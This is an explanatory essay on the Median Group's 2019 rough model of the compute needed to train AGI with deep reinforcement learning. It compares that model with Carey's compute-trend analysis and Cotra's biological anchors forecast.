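# The Median Group's 2019 estimate of the compute needed to train AGI with deep reinforcement learning

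## Why deep reinforcement learning looked like a possible route to AGI in 2018 and 2019

*Feasibility of Training an AGI using Deep Reinforcement Learning: A Very Rough Estimate* (2019) is a short report by Baeo Maltinsky and colleagues at the Median Group, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California. It presents a rough numerical model of whether deep reinforcement learning, one proposed route to artificial general intelligence, was feasible, and includes the code. The model suggests that this route was not credible in the near term.

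Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives much the same definition, and contrasts AGI with narrow AI, which may be very good at one task and useless at any other. In the late 2010s many researchers expected to reach AGI through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are tuned by trial and error during training.

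*AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of general learning agents, describes reinforcement learning as the framework of choice for most people working towards AGI. But the ideas behind the best-known deep RL program of the time, which learned to play computer games, dated from the early 1990s, and the paper considers the recent successes more engineering than science. Arguably, the breakthroughs that AGI needed had yet to come. The alternative was that existing methods only needed far more computation. A few months later, a program for the board game Go made that alternative easier to believe.

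### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's London AI company, presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started by imitating human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero instead started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, given only the rules and the positions of the stones.

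The training is a loop. A neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, *p*, and a single number, *v*, that estimates who will win. Before each move a search procedure runs 1,600 simulated lines of play from the current position. Each simulation picks the moves with the highest sum of two quantities: the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and a bonus that is large for moves with a high *p* and shrinks as the search visits them more often. The visit counts yield a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually much stronger than *p*. The program plays the game out using π, and the result, *z*, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changes the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

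(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad predictions of the winner. The second penalises the difference between the network's move probabilities and the better ones from the search. The last keeps the parameters small, which helps prevent overfitting. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games, which the network then trains on.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run, which lasted three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

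This last comparison mattered to people thinking about AGI because a system that learns from human examples may stop at the human level, and this system, which learned without them, had passed it. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials. The *Nature* news story *Self taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* called the ability to train without human input a crucial step towards a general AI.

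AlphaGo Zero was expensive to train. DeepMind's paper does not give the number of machines that generated the games, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, calculated it from the paper's other figures. Playing 4.9 million games in three days, at about 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, would require 1,595 machines with four of Google's AI chips in each. Renting those chips at Google's public price of $6.50 an hour each would have cost about $3 million for the three-day run and $35 million for the 40-day run. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of the rental price and settled on roughly $10 million for the whole experiment, including trial runs.

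Forecasters compare computers with brains by counting operations, because money is a poor unit for the comparison. Nearly all of a neural network's work consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second, and a system's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Much of the writing from 2018 uses the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, which lists AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master, as the first systems above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the training compute of any system before them.

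### From a brain to a training figure

A human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, and it acquires most of its skills within a few decades. Suppose that it does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain of a thirty-year-old has done

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a learning algorithm were as good as the brain's, 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train it to an adult level. AlphaGo Zero had used about a sixth of that. By this estimate, AGI no longer required unimaginably powerful computers, and the discussion moved to whether the estimate's two assumptions were sound.

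The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s looks like the less reliable of the two. AI Impacts, a Berkeley project that studies AI timelines and published Carey's analysis, had collected estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. The range is wide because the estimates measure different things. The roboticist Hans Moravec produced the lowest by looking at how much calculation machine vision software needs to do the work of the retina and scaling that up to the whole brain. The median corresponds roughly to simulating the electrical behaviour of every neuron. Carey derives it from 10¹¹ neurons at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, although that product is nearer 10¹⁷. The highest is for simulating the brain's metabolism molecule by molecule.

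A machine that thinks as well as a person would not obviously need to simulate the brain's molecules. Carey concedes that only some fraction of the computation in a brain simulation would count as thinking, so the higher estimates probably overstate what AGI requires. But the low estimates are also questionable, because they extrapolate from one well-understood piece of tissue to the rest of the brain.

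The other assumption, about the algorithm, is harder to quantify. According to Carey, a lifetime of brain computation would produce adult intelligence only if the AI learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data, and with similar knowledge built in at the start. A bigger computer would not meet any of these conditions. The built-in knowledge is especially problematic because a newborn's brain is the product of a very long period of evolution, which could be considered the real training. *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, presents both this view and an alternative that likens the genome to the program code that engineers write. Under the alternative, a training run should be compared with the individual's lifetime, again about a billion seconds.

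### The growth of training compute

In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez showed how quickly the largest training runs were growing. Their analysis for OpenAI, now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that was trained on two graphics chips in under a week. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed the chips ran at about a third of their theoretical maximum. The two methods give similar results for AlexNet, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

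The compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months (3.5 in the first version). AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original comparison with Moore's law for computer chips, under which a doubling every 18 months would have produced a 12-fold increase over the same period. Better chips account for part of the growth, but it mostly happened because researchers had found ways to use many more chips at once and their employers had been willing to pay for them. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, because the largest runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

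In July 2018, Carey estimated how long anyone could afford this growth. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, far too slowly to offset a tenfold yearly growth in use, so the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government could continue a little longer. One per cent of US GDP, roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project, was $200 billion, and the cost would reach that in 5 to 6 years. Specialised chips that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years. Carey therefore expected the growth to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

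Carey chose three milestones that the trend might pass before then. The first is a human childhood, which is 18 years of brain computation instead of the 30 used above. The second is a brain running for roughly 300 years, to account for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, and a person playing one game an hour without sleeping would take 285 years to play that many. The third is the evolution of the brain, for which Carey used an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom of 10²⁵ neurons simulated for a billion years, at anything from 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per neuron per second. The table converts the milestones to FLOP, with the 300-year row calculated from the same brain estimates.

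| Milestone | Lowest estimate | Median estimate | Highest estimate | When the trend reaches the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood (18 years) | 2 × 10²² | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10³³ | about 3.5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero's games (about 300 years) | 3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³⁴ | about 4.6 years |
| Evolution of the brain | 3 × 10⁴¹ | none given | 3 × 10⁵¹ | far beyond the end of the trend |

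On Moravec's estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already passed the childhood milestone, but it clearly lacked the general abilities of an eighteen-year-old. This is evidence against either Moravec's estimate or the assumption that the algorithms were as good as a brain's, and the table can't settle which. On the median estimate, the trend would reach the childhood milestone at about the time private companies could no longer afford to continue it, and reaching the 300-year milestone would almost require government funding.

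Carey thought AGI would be easier than the evolution milestone implies, because human designers can supply most of the algorithm without simulating its discovery. Carey was undecided about the 300-year milestone. General intelligence should take more examples than Go because there is more to learn, but AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, and the original AlphaGo, which had human games to learn from, needed only about a tenth as many examples. If Carey had counted all 29 million games from the 40-day run, the milestone would have been 3,300 years instead of 300.

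Others saw the same growth in computation as a bad sign for AGI. Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the progress of those years looked less impressive given the enormous increase in computation behind it, and that the increase could not continue. His argument has some force, because people saw what the programs could do before they learned how much computation the programs had used, and it is natural to think less of the algorithms after learning that. There was also doubt about whether success at Go would carry over to other tasks. A program can play millions of games against itself in three days because Go has exact rules and a computer can run it very fast, and hardly any human work is like that.

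### The Median Group

Jessica Taylor, Bryce Hidysmith, Jack Gallagher, Ben Hoffman, Colleen McKenzie and Baeo Maltinsky founded the Median Group in 2018 to research global risks, including when AGI might arrive. The group spent almost nothing in its first two years.

The group's other model of AI timelines deliberately leaves out computation. The group listed the major technical insights in the history of AI, with their dates and discoverers. A user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights people have already had, and the model calculates how long the rest will take. Taylor and colleagues published a revised version in 2019. They counted insights because they thought that computing power is costly and finite, and that distributing it well will not by itself keep AI advancing.

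The deep RL scenario, by contrast, assumes that the necessary insights already exist and that only computation is lacking, so it can be assessed with arithmetic like Carey's. Carey drew on an early Median Group model for the figure of 2.5 million games, and noted that the model contained a "difficulty ratio" for the gap between learning Go and learning general intelligence. The 2019 report has a similar parameter, a difficulty multiplier for how much harder real life is to learn than Go.

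## The Median Group's model and its conclusion

Several months before writing up its model, the Median Group heard a scenario in which AGI might arrive in the near future. The approach was more or less to simulate a large number of people and have them work on the problem. This surprised the group's members, and they built a rough model to find out whether it was feasible.

A simulated person who can do research already meets the usual definition of AGI, so nearly all the difficulty lies in making the first one. With deep RL, developers would put a neural network in an environment rich enough to teach it what people learn while growing up, and reward it for competent behaviour until it was as capable as an adult. They could then run as many copies as they had computers for. The plan is attractive because it needs no new theory, only a larger network and a richer environment than AlphaGo Zero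 had.

The group rejected the scenario as a near-term route to AGI, but did not consider the model a rigorous estimate and hoped only to give a loose sense of the quantities involved. The model is a notebook of text and runnable code. The notebook and its data are in the group's "numbers" repository on GitHub, so anyone who disagrees with the model's quantities or structure can change them. The group's own summary gives no figures for the inputs, the cost or the date. The model is probably older than the 2019 report, since Carey was using an early version in July 2018 and Jessica Taylor later dated the work to that year.

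Publishing the code also made the argument easy to check, which Taylor thought was rare in discussions of AGI. In a separate 2019 essay, Taylor argued that people who expect AGI soon also tend to favour secrecy because they think the details are dangerous, so outsiders can't audit their reasoning. This is a fair complaint, although someone who knew a short route to AGI would have good reason to keep it secret.

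### A worked example

The model's least certain input is the difficulty multiplier. An example with round numbers, which are not the group's own, shows how much the multiplier can change the estimate.

Suppose that the scenario calls for 1,000 simulated people, and that training each of them takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the lifetime figure from the previous section. AlphaGo Zero used about a sixth of that, so 10²⁴ FLOP is also a reasonable guess at what a person would cost if real life were about as easy to learn as Go. The total is then

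1,000 people × 10²⁴ FLOP × difficulty multiplier.

With a multiplier of 1 this comes to 10²⁷ FLOP. Multipliers of 10³ and 10⁶ raise it to 10³⁰ and 10³³.

The forum post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* puts the 2019 price of 10²⁴ FLOP at about $10 million. Carey's figure for the cost of AlphaGo Zero, which includes trial runs, implies a price about six times higher, a difference too small to matter much here. The last column of the table assumes that no one would spend more than $200 billion, Carey's figure for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that computation gets ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years.

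| Difficulty multiplier | Training compute | Cost at 2019 prices | Wait until $200 billion is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ FLOP | $10 billion | none |
| 10³ | 10³⁰ FLOP | $10 trillion | 7 to 20 years |
| 10⁶ | 10³³ FLOP | $10 quadrillion | 19 to 56 years |

A large technology company could have paid for the project in the first row in 2019, but the one in the second row would have cost ten times what the world spent on computer hardware in a year. With a multiplier above only 20, even a government project on that scale would have had to wait for cheaper chips. Carey similarly concluded that once the rapid growth in spending stopped, the largest experiments could grow only as fast as chips improved, so the highest estimates of the brain's computation would probably stay out of reach for decades.

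The number of people matters less than it seems to, because software can be copied. If one training run produced one capable simulated person, the developers would not have to train the other 999, and the total would fall by a factor of 1,000. Running all 1,000 for a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $300 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, makes the general point that the hardware needed to run an AI system is not enough to create it, because training involves running the system many times. At a multiplier of 10³ or more, training even one person would cost far more than running all 1,000 for a year.

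Taylor later described the model's result as "somewhat dependent" on the difficulty multiplier. In the illustration, the result depends almost entirely on it, but other inputs could weaken that dependence. At the median estimate of the brain's computation, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a thirty-year life takes 10²⁷ FLOP, and a thousand such lives take 10³⁰ FLOP before any multiplier. Inputs like these would rule out the scenario even if real life were no harder than Go.

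### Why Go is a poor guide to the multiplier

Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. A game lasts a couple of hundred moves and ends with a clear winner, so the program soon gets feedback on its play. Both players can see the whole board. The rules are exact, which makes AlphaGo Zero's search possible, and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A person learning to run a business has none of these advantages. The results may take years to appear, luck affects them, and nobody can try a decision 1,600 times before making it.

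All of this suggests that the multiplier is well above 1, but it doesn't show whether it is 100 or a billion. Calculating the ratio between two tasks requires measuring both, and AlphaGo Zero provides a measurement only for Go. Theory is little help, because even the success at Go is hard to explain. Jang (2026), in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, finds it mysterious that a network of about ten layers can replace a simulation that goes so deep into the tree of possible moves. If researchers can't explain why a small network is enough for Go, they are unlikely to predict how large a network or how much experience a much messier problem would need.

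Human learning times could be used to estimate the multiplier instead, but they may understate it. A serious student of Go may need ten or fifteen years to become a professional, nearly as long as it takes to grow up, which suggests a multiplier close to 1. However, evolution prepared people to walk, talk and deal with one another, but not to play Go. A neural network starts without any such preparation, so the difference in difficulty between the two tasks could be much larger for the network than for a child.

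The strategy game StarCraft II provides a better comparison. Players command armies in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the level of the top players, and *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay sceptical of near-term AGI, puts AlphaStar's reinforcement learning at 60,000 years of play. By Carey's method, AlphaGo Zero needed between 285 and 3,300 years to learn Go, so AlphaStar took roughly 20 to 200 times as much experience as AlphaGo Zero.

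This figure is crude, and it counts years of play rather than FLOP. It probably understates the difference between the games, since AlphaStar learned partly from human examples and AlphaGo Zero did not. StarCraft II also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so real life should be harder still. The thousand thirty-year lives in the worked example add up to 30,000 years, half of what AlphaStar needed to learn a single game. A multiplier of 1 therefore looks much too optimistic for the methods of 2019.

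Two considerations, however, make a multiplier of 10⁶ harder to defend, though neither is quantified. First, AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero each learned one task from scratch, whereas everyday skills overlap, and somebody who can read finds most other subjects easier. Learning them all could therefore take much less compute than learning each one separately. Second, the simulated people would need only the skills that the research required.

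### Environments, algorithms and human data

Besides training compute, the scenario would require computation to simulate an environment. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but the simulated people would need surroundings in which they could learn about objects, language and each other. If simulating those surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as simulating the people, it would increase the total about a thousandfold. The people could share one world, which would reduce the computation needed per person, but it is unclear how detailed that world would have to be.

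The alternative is to train robots in the real world, where the environment takes no compute but nobody can speed it up. A fleet of 10,000 robots would take three years to collect the 30,000 years of experience in the worked example, or 3,000 years if the multiplier were 10³.

Someone would also have to design the environment. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a post on LessWrong, argues that better environments could make a big difference over the coming decades, partly because researchers were running out of prominent challenges like Go and StarCraft. The post concedes that the case for environments already holding the field back is much weaker. If the argument is right, a developer with unlimited chips might still lack a suitable training environment, and an estimate in FLOP would not show this.

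Better algorithms reduce the cost. According to Jang, the open-source program KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, cut the compute needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang dates this to 2020, and isn't certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. In the worked example, the same saving would reduce the $10 trillion in the second row to $250 billion, close to what a government might conceivably spend, and the $10 quadrillion in the third row to $250 trillion, which is still impossible.

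KataGo also complicates the multiplier, which measures the difficulty of real life relative to Go. If KataGo's improvements work only for Go, Go has become 40 times easier while real life is as hard as before, so the multiplier should rise 40-fold. If they work for everything, the multiplier stays the same and the estimate for AGI falls. An estimate based on AlphaGo Zero doesn't show which case is true.

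Imitating the brain might save much more compute. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* starts from the premise that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, so there is no reason to expect both to need the same amount of data. If somebody discovered that algorithm, a single simulated person might require about 10²⁴ FLOP after all. But that discovery would be the kind of new idea that the scenario was supposed to do without.

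Training on human data can also reduce the compute needed. StarCraft II was too complex for AlphaStar to learn from scratch, so it first learned to imitate people from a large set of recorded games supplied by the developer, Blizzard. For more general abilities, the obvious source is text. The post on environments suggests taking the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and carefully annotating which passages contain good reasoning. A network that began by imitating people would not have to discover language or arithmetic by trial and error, so its difficulty multiplier could be far lower. It might still have a great deal to learn, since AlphaStar's 60,000 years of play came after it had learned to imitate people.

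A user of the Median Group's notebook could account for some of this by changing the multiplier or adding a term for the environment. But the adjustments are large, some raise the estimate while others lower it, and they are about as uncertain as the original multiplier.

### One route and the date of AGI

The group's conclusion covered only deep RL over a short period. It is compatible with AGI arriving soon by some other method, or with deep RL succeeding decades later, when computation is much cheaper. Concluding that AGI was far off would require a further premise, such as that every other route also required something out of reach.

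The group's insights model comes closer to supplying one. The forum post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what AI can do without using more resources, and shares the group's assumption that AGI will require new insights. But neither of the group's models covers a case where a modest insight cuts the compute needed for learning by a factor of a hundred and growth in spending provides the rest.

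Some years later, Taylor took part in a forum discussion about whether to have children, given how fast AI was advancing. Taylor did not expect the next 30 years to produce a superintelligence that could build the technology it runs on and grow rapidly from there, and doubted that AI would entirely automate programming in that time. When another participant asked for a summary of these views, Taylor cited both models but warned that it was hard to estimate how difficult real life is compared with AlphaGo.

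Taylor's other reasons in the discussion also concerned the difference between games and real life. AI did better at self-contained problems that resembled schoolwork than at work that depends on a lot of mostly unrecorded context, such as managing a salesperson's customer relationships. Household robots still couldn't wash the dishes, and self-driving cars had arrived more slowly than people expected. These observations support a high difficulty multiplier, at least for the methods of the time. But a high multiplier is evidence only against learning by trial and error from scratch, so the 30-year forecast depended mostly on the insights model and on Taylor's judgement that the tasks that were hard for AI would stay hard.

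## How the estimate compares with the biological anchors report of 2020

A year after the Median Group's report, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, attempted a similar but much more extensive estimate. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), equates a change of that size with economic growth about ten times faster than usual.

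The Median Group assessed one route to AGI. Cotra estimated training compute in six ways and gave each a probability. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, and how fast cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would increase the compute available. From these she calculated the probability, for each year, that someone can afford the training.

### The six anchors

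Three of the anchors, with 65 per cent of the weight between them, start from the size of the brain. Cotra assumes that a transformative neural network would do 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. It would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The amount of training data comes from measurements of how existing networks scale. The formula is

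training compute = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the FLOP per second of experience, P is the number of parameters and K·P^α is the number of data points. H is the horizon length, the seconds of experience in each data point. More exactly, it is how much experience a model needs, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

In one example Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, a network of the size above needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each data point lasts a year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes

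10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP,

which is within a factor of two of her median for long horizons.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain running for 32 years | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
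| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, 9 hours to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor begins with the familiar 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text and was still less useful than a person in almost any language-related job. She then ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, and assigned less probability to everything from there up to 10²⁷. Companies could already afford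 training runs in much of that range, and would presumably have paid for one if it produced transformative AI. These changes to the probabilities moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

In the genome anchor, the parameters to be trained are the 750 million bytes of the human genome, because evolution searched among compact genomes rather than whole brains. Each data point would still last years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. If they could, a program that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train, but nobody had produced one.

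For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates the computation in all animal nervous systems up to modern humans:

1. The first animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. The typical animal over that period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time.
3. A nematode has some 7,500 synapses and does perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, so the whole population did 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
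4. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

There is some justification for using worms as the typical animal. Today's seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than the worms do, and there were no people for nearly all of the period. The total is also close to the lowest figure in Carey's table, 3 × 10⁴¹, which came from a separate estimate of the number of neurons.

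### From compute to dates

All these figures assume 2020 algorithms. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the figures every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until the figures had fallen by a factor of 100 to 100,000. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. She also forecast that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

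By a rough calculation, the compute required under the medium-horizon anchor falls a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, by about 2040. In 2045 a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP, so 1 per cent of US GDP, about $400 billion, buys 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Training therefore becomes affordable in the mid-2040s under this anchor. The same calculation gives the late 2020s for the lifetime anchor and the late 2070s for the evolution anchor.

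Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the combined forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Strictly, these are the dates by which someone could afford to train such a system, which would be finished somewhat later.

In 2022 Cotra moved to earlier dates, giving a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. She had previously pictured a system that could do almost any scientist's work. Her main reason for the change was that she now thought automating AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems could automate the rest. She also found short horizons more plausible for that kind of work. A smaller correction was that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

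Cotra's more recent forecasts are for different milestones, but they support the same conclusion. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost completely automated that year. Within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she judged her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the 2020 forecast was too late mostly because it assumed algorithms would improve too slowly. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition networks, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a result that nobody has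 achieved yet. Her assumption amounts to about 30 per cent improvement a year, while Epoch AI's later data suggest 200 per cent, a threefold gain. Over five years, the first rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 240. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of Cotra's model, which moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

### Horizon length and the difficulty multiplier

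| | Median Group | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AGI, in the form of simulated people | Transformative AI |
| Training route | Deep RL | Mainly large neural networks, by any training method |
| Biological inputs | Human learners; the group's summary gives no brain figure | Brain computation, genome size, a human lifetime, evolutionary history |
| Task difficulty | One multiplier relative to Go | Network size, number of data points and horizon length |
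| Algorithmic progress | The scenario assumes that existing methods are enough | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit |
| Uncertainty | Users can change the inputs | Probability distributions for compute, single values for the trends |
| Output | The route is not credible in the near term | A probability for each year |

The difficulty multiplier and the horizon length both help account for the difference between a game and real life. In Cotra's formula, compute is proportional to horizon length, so lengthening each data point from a minute to a year raises the total about 500,000-fold. Raising the multiplier by the same factor would raise the total in the previous section's worked example just as much.

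But horizon length covers only the delay before useful feedback, while the multiplier also has to cover the size of the network and the number of examples. AlphaStar shows why it can help to separate these factors. Cotra counts 400,000 years of play for AlphaStar, far more than the 60,000 used in the previous section, which would be roughly 120 to 1,400 times AlphaGo Zero's experience. Yet she puts AlphaStar's training compute at about 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than AlphaGo Zero's, partly because AlphaGo Zero used so much computation per game to search before every move. The multiplier between Go and StarCraft II is therefore in the hundreds for experience but about 1 for compute. The Median Group was estimating compute, so the comparison with StarCraft II is weaker evidence for a high multiplier than it appears from the years of play.

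Horizon length is no easier to estimate than the multiplier. Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. The argument for long horizons is that a transformative system would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a similar period of experience to tell which of two similar networks learns better.

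There are several ways around this. People can reward actions that usually pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. A long decision can also consist of many short steps of reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, by training its network on the results of its search. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 won matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only 2 minutes, because its excellent tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

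Real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of about 32 years. Lowering the share from 80 per cent to 20 per cent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, a factor of about 150,000.

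Horizon length has the advantage that researchers could test it on existing systems, whereas there is no such test for the difficulty multiplier. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a forum post, proposes dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon. For a language model, learning to predict text has a horizon of 1, and later training on human ratings arguably has a longer one. The post's author had not tried this but thought that fairly simple experiments would be informative.

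Horizon length is also easy to confuse with the "time horizon" used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces discussion of AI horizons back to Cotra's definition, but the two quantities differ, because a system can learn from short data points and still complete long tasks.

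### Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected Cotra's approach. He argued that brains and computers use computation as differently as they use energy, so there is no reason to expect AGI to need the same amount of computation as a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, how much compute AGI needs depends on what researchers know about building it, which they can't learn from biology. Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, predicting human-level AI for about 2010. In 2008, supercomputers reached the speed he had specified, but human-level AI did not follow.

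Yudkowsky also thought that an estimate based on today's methods would probably be too high in a decade or two, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less compute. Cotra's model included algorithmic progress, but he doubted that a steady rate of improvement could represent the invention of an entirely different method.

Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about how people will develop transformative AI that Cotra does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive.

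The argument from evolution is a good defence of the upper limit, because it holds even if brains and computers work in completely different ways, as long as engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection. A lower limit is harder to defend, because a sufficiently good algorithm might need less computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime.

Later events supported Cotra on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Astral Codex Ten finds that, as of 2026, no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky had thought that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because researchers would find something better, and early success through deep learning now looks likely. Cotra's biggest mistake was in the part of the model that represents growing knowledge,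 which Yudkowsky thought was the hardest to forecast. However, correcting that part moves the forecast to about 2030, so the rest of the model was evidently useful.

The 20-watt argument is weaker against the Median Group's estimate because the group's multiplier compares one AI task with another, though the argument still applies to the brain figures in the worked example. The argument about better methods applies to any forecast of when AGI will arrive, but it does not refute the group's narrower conclusion that deep RL as it existed in 2019 would not produce AGI soon.

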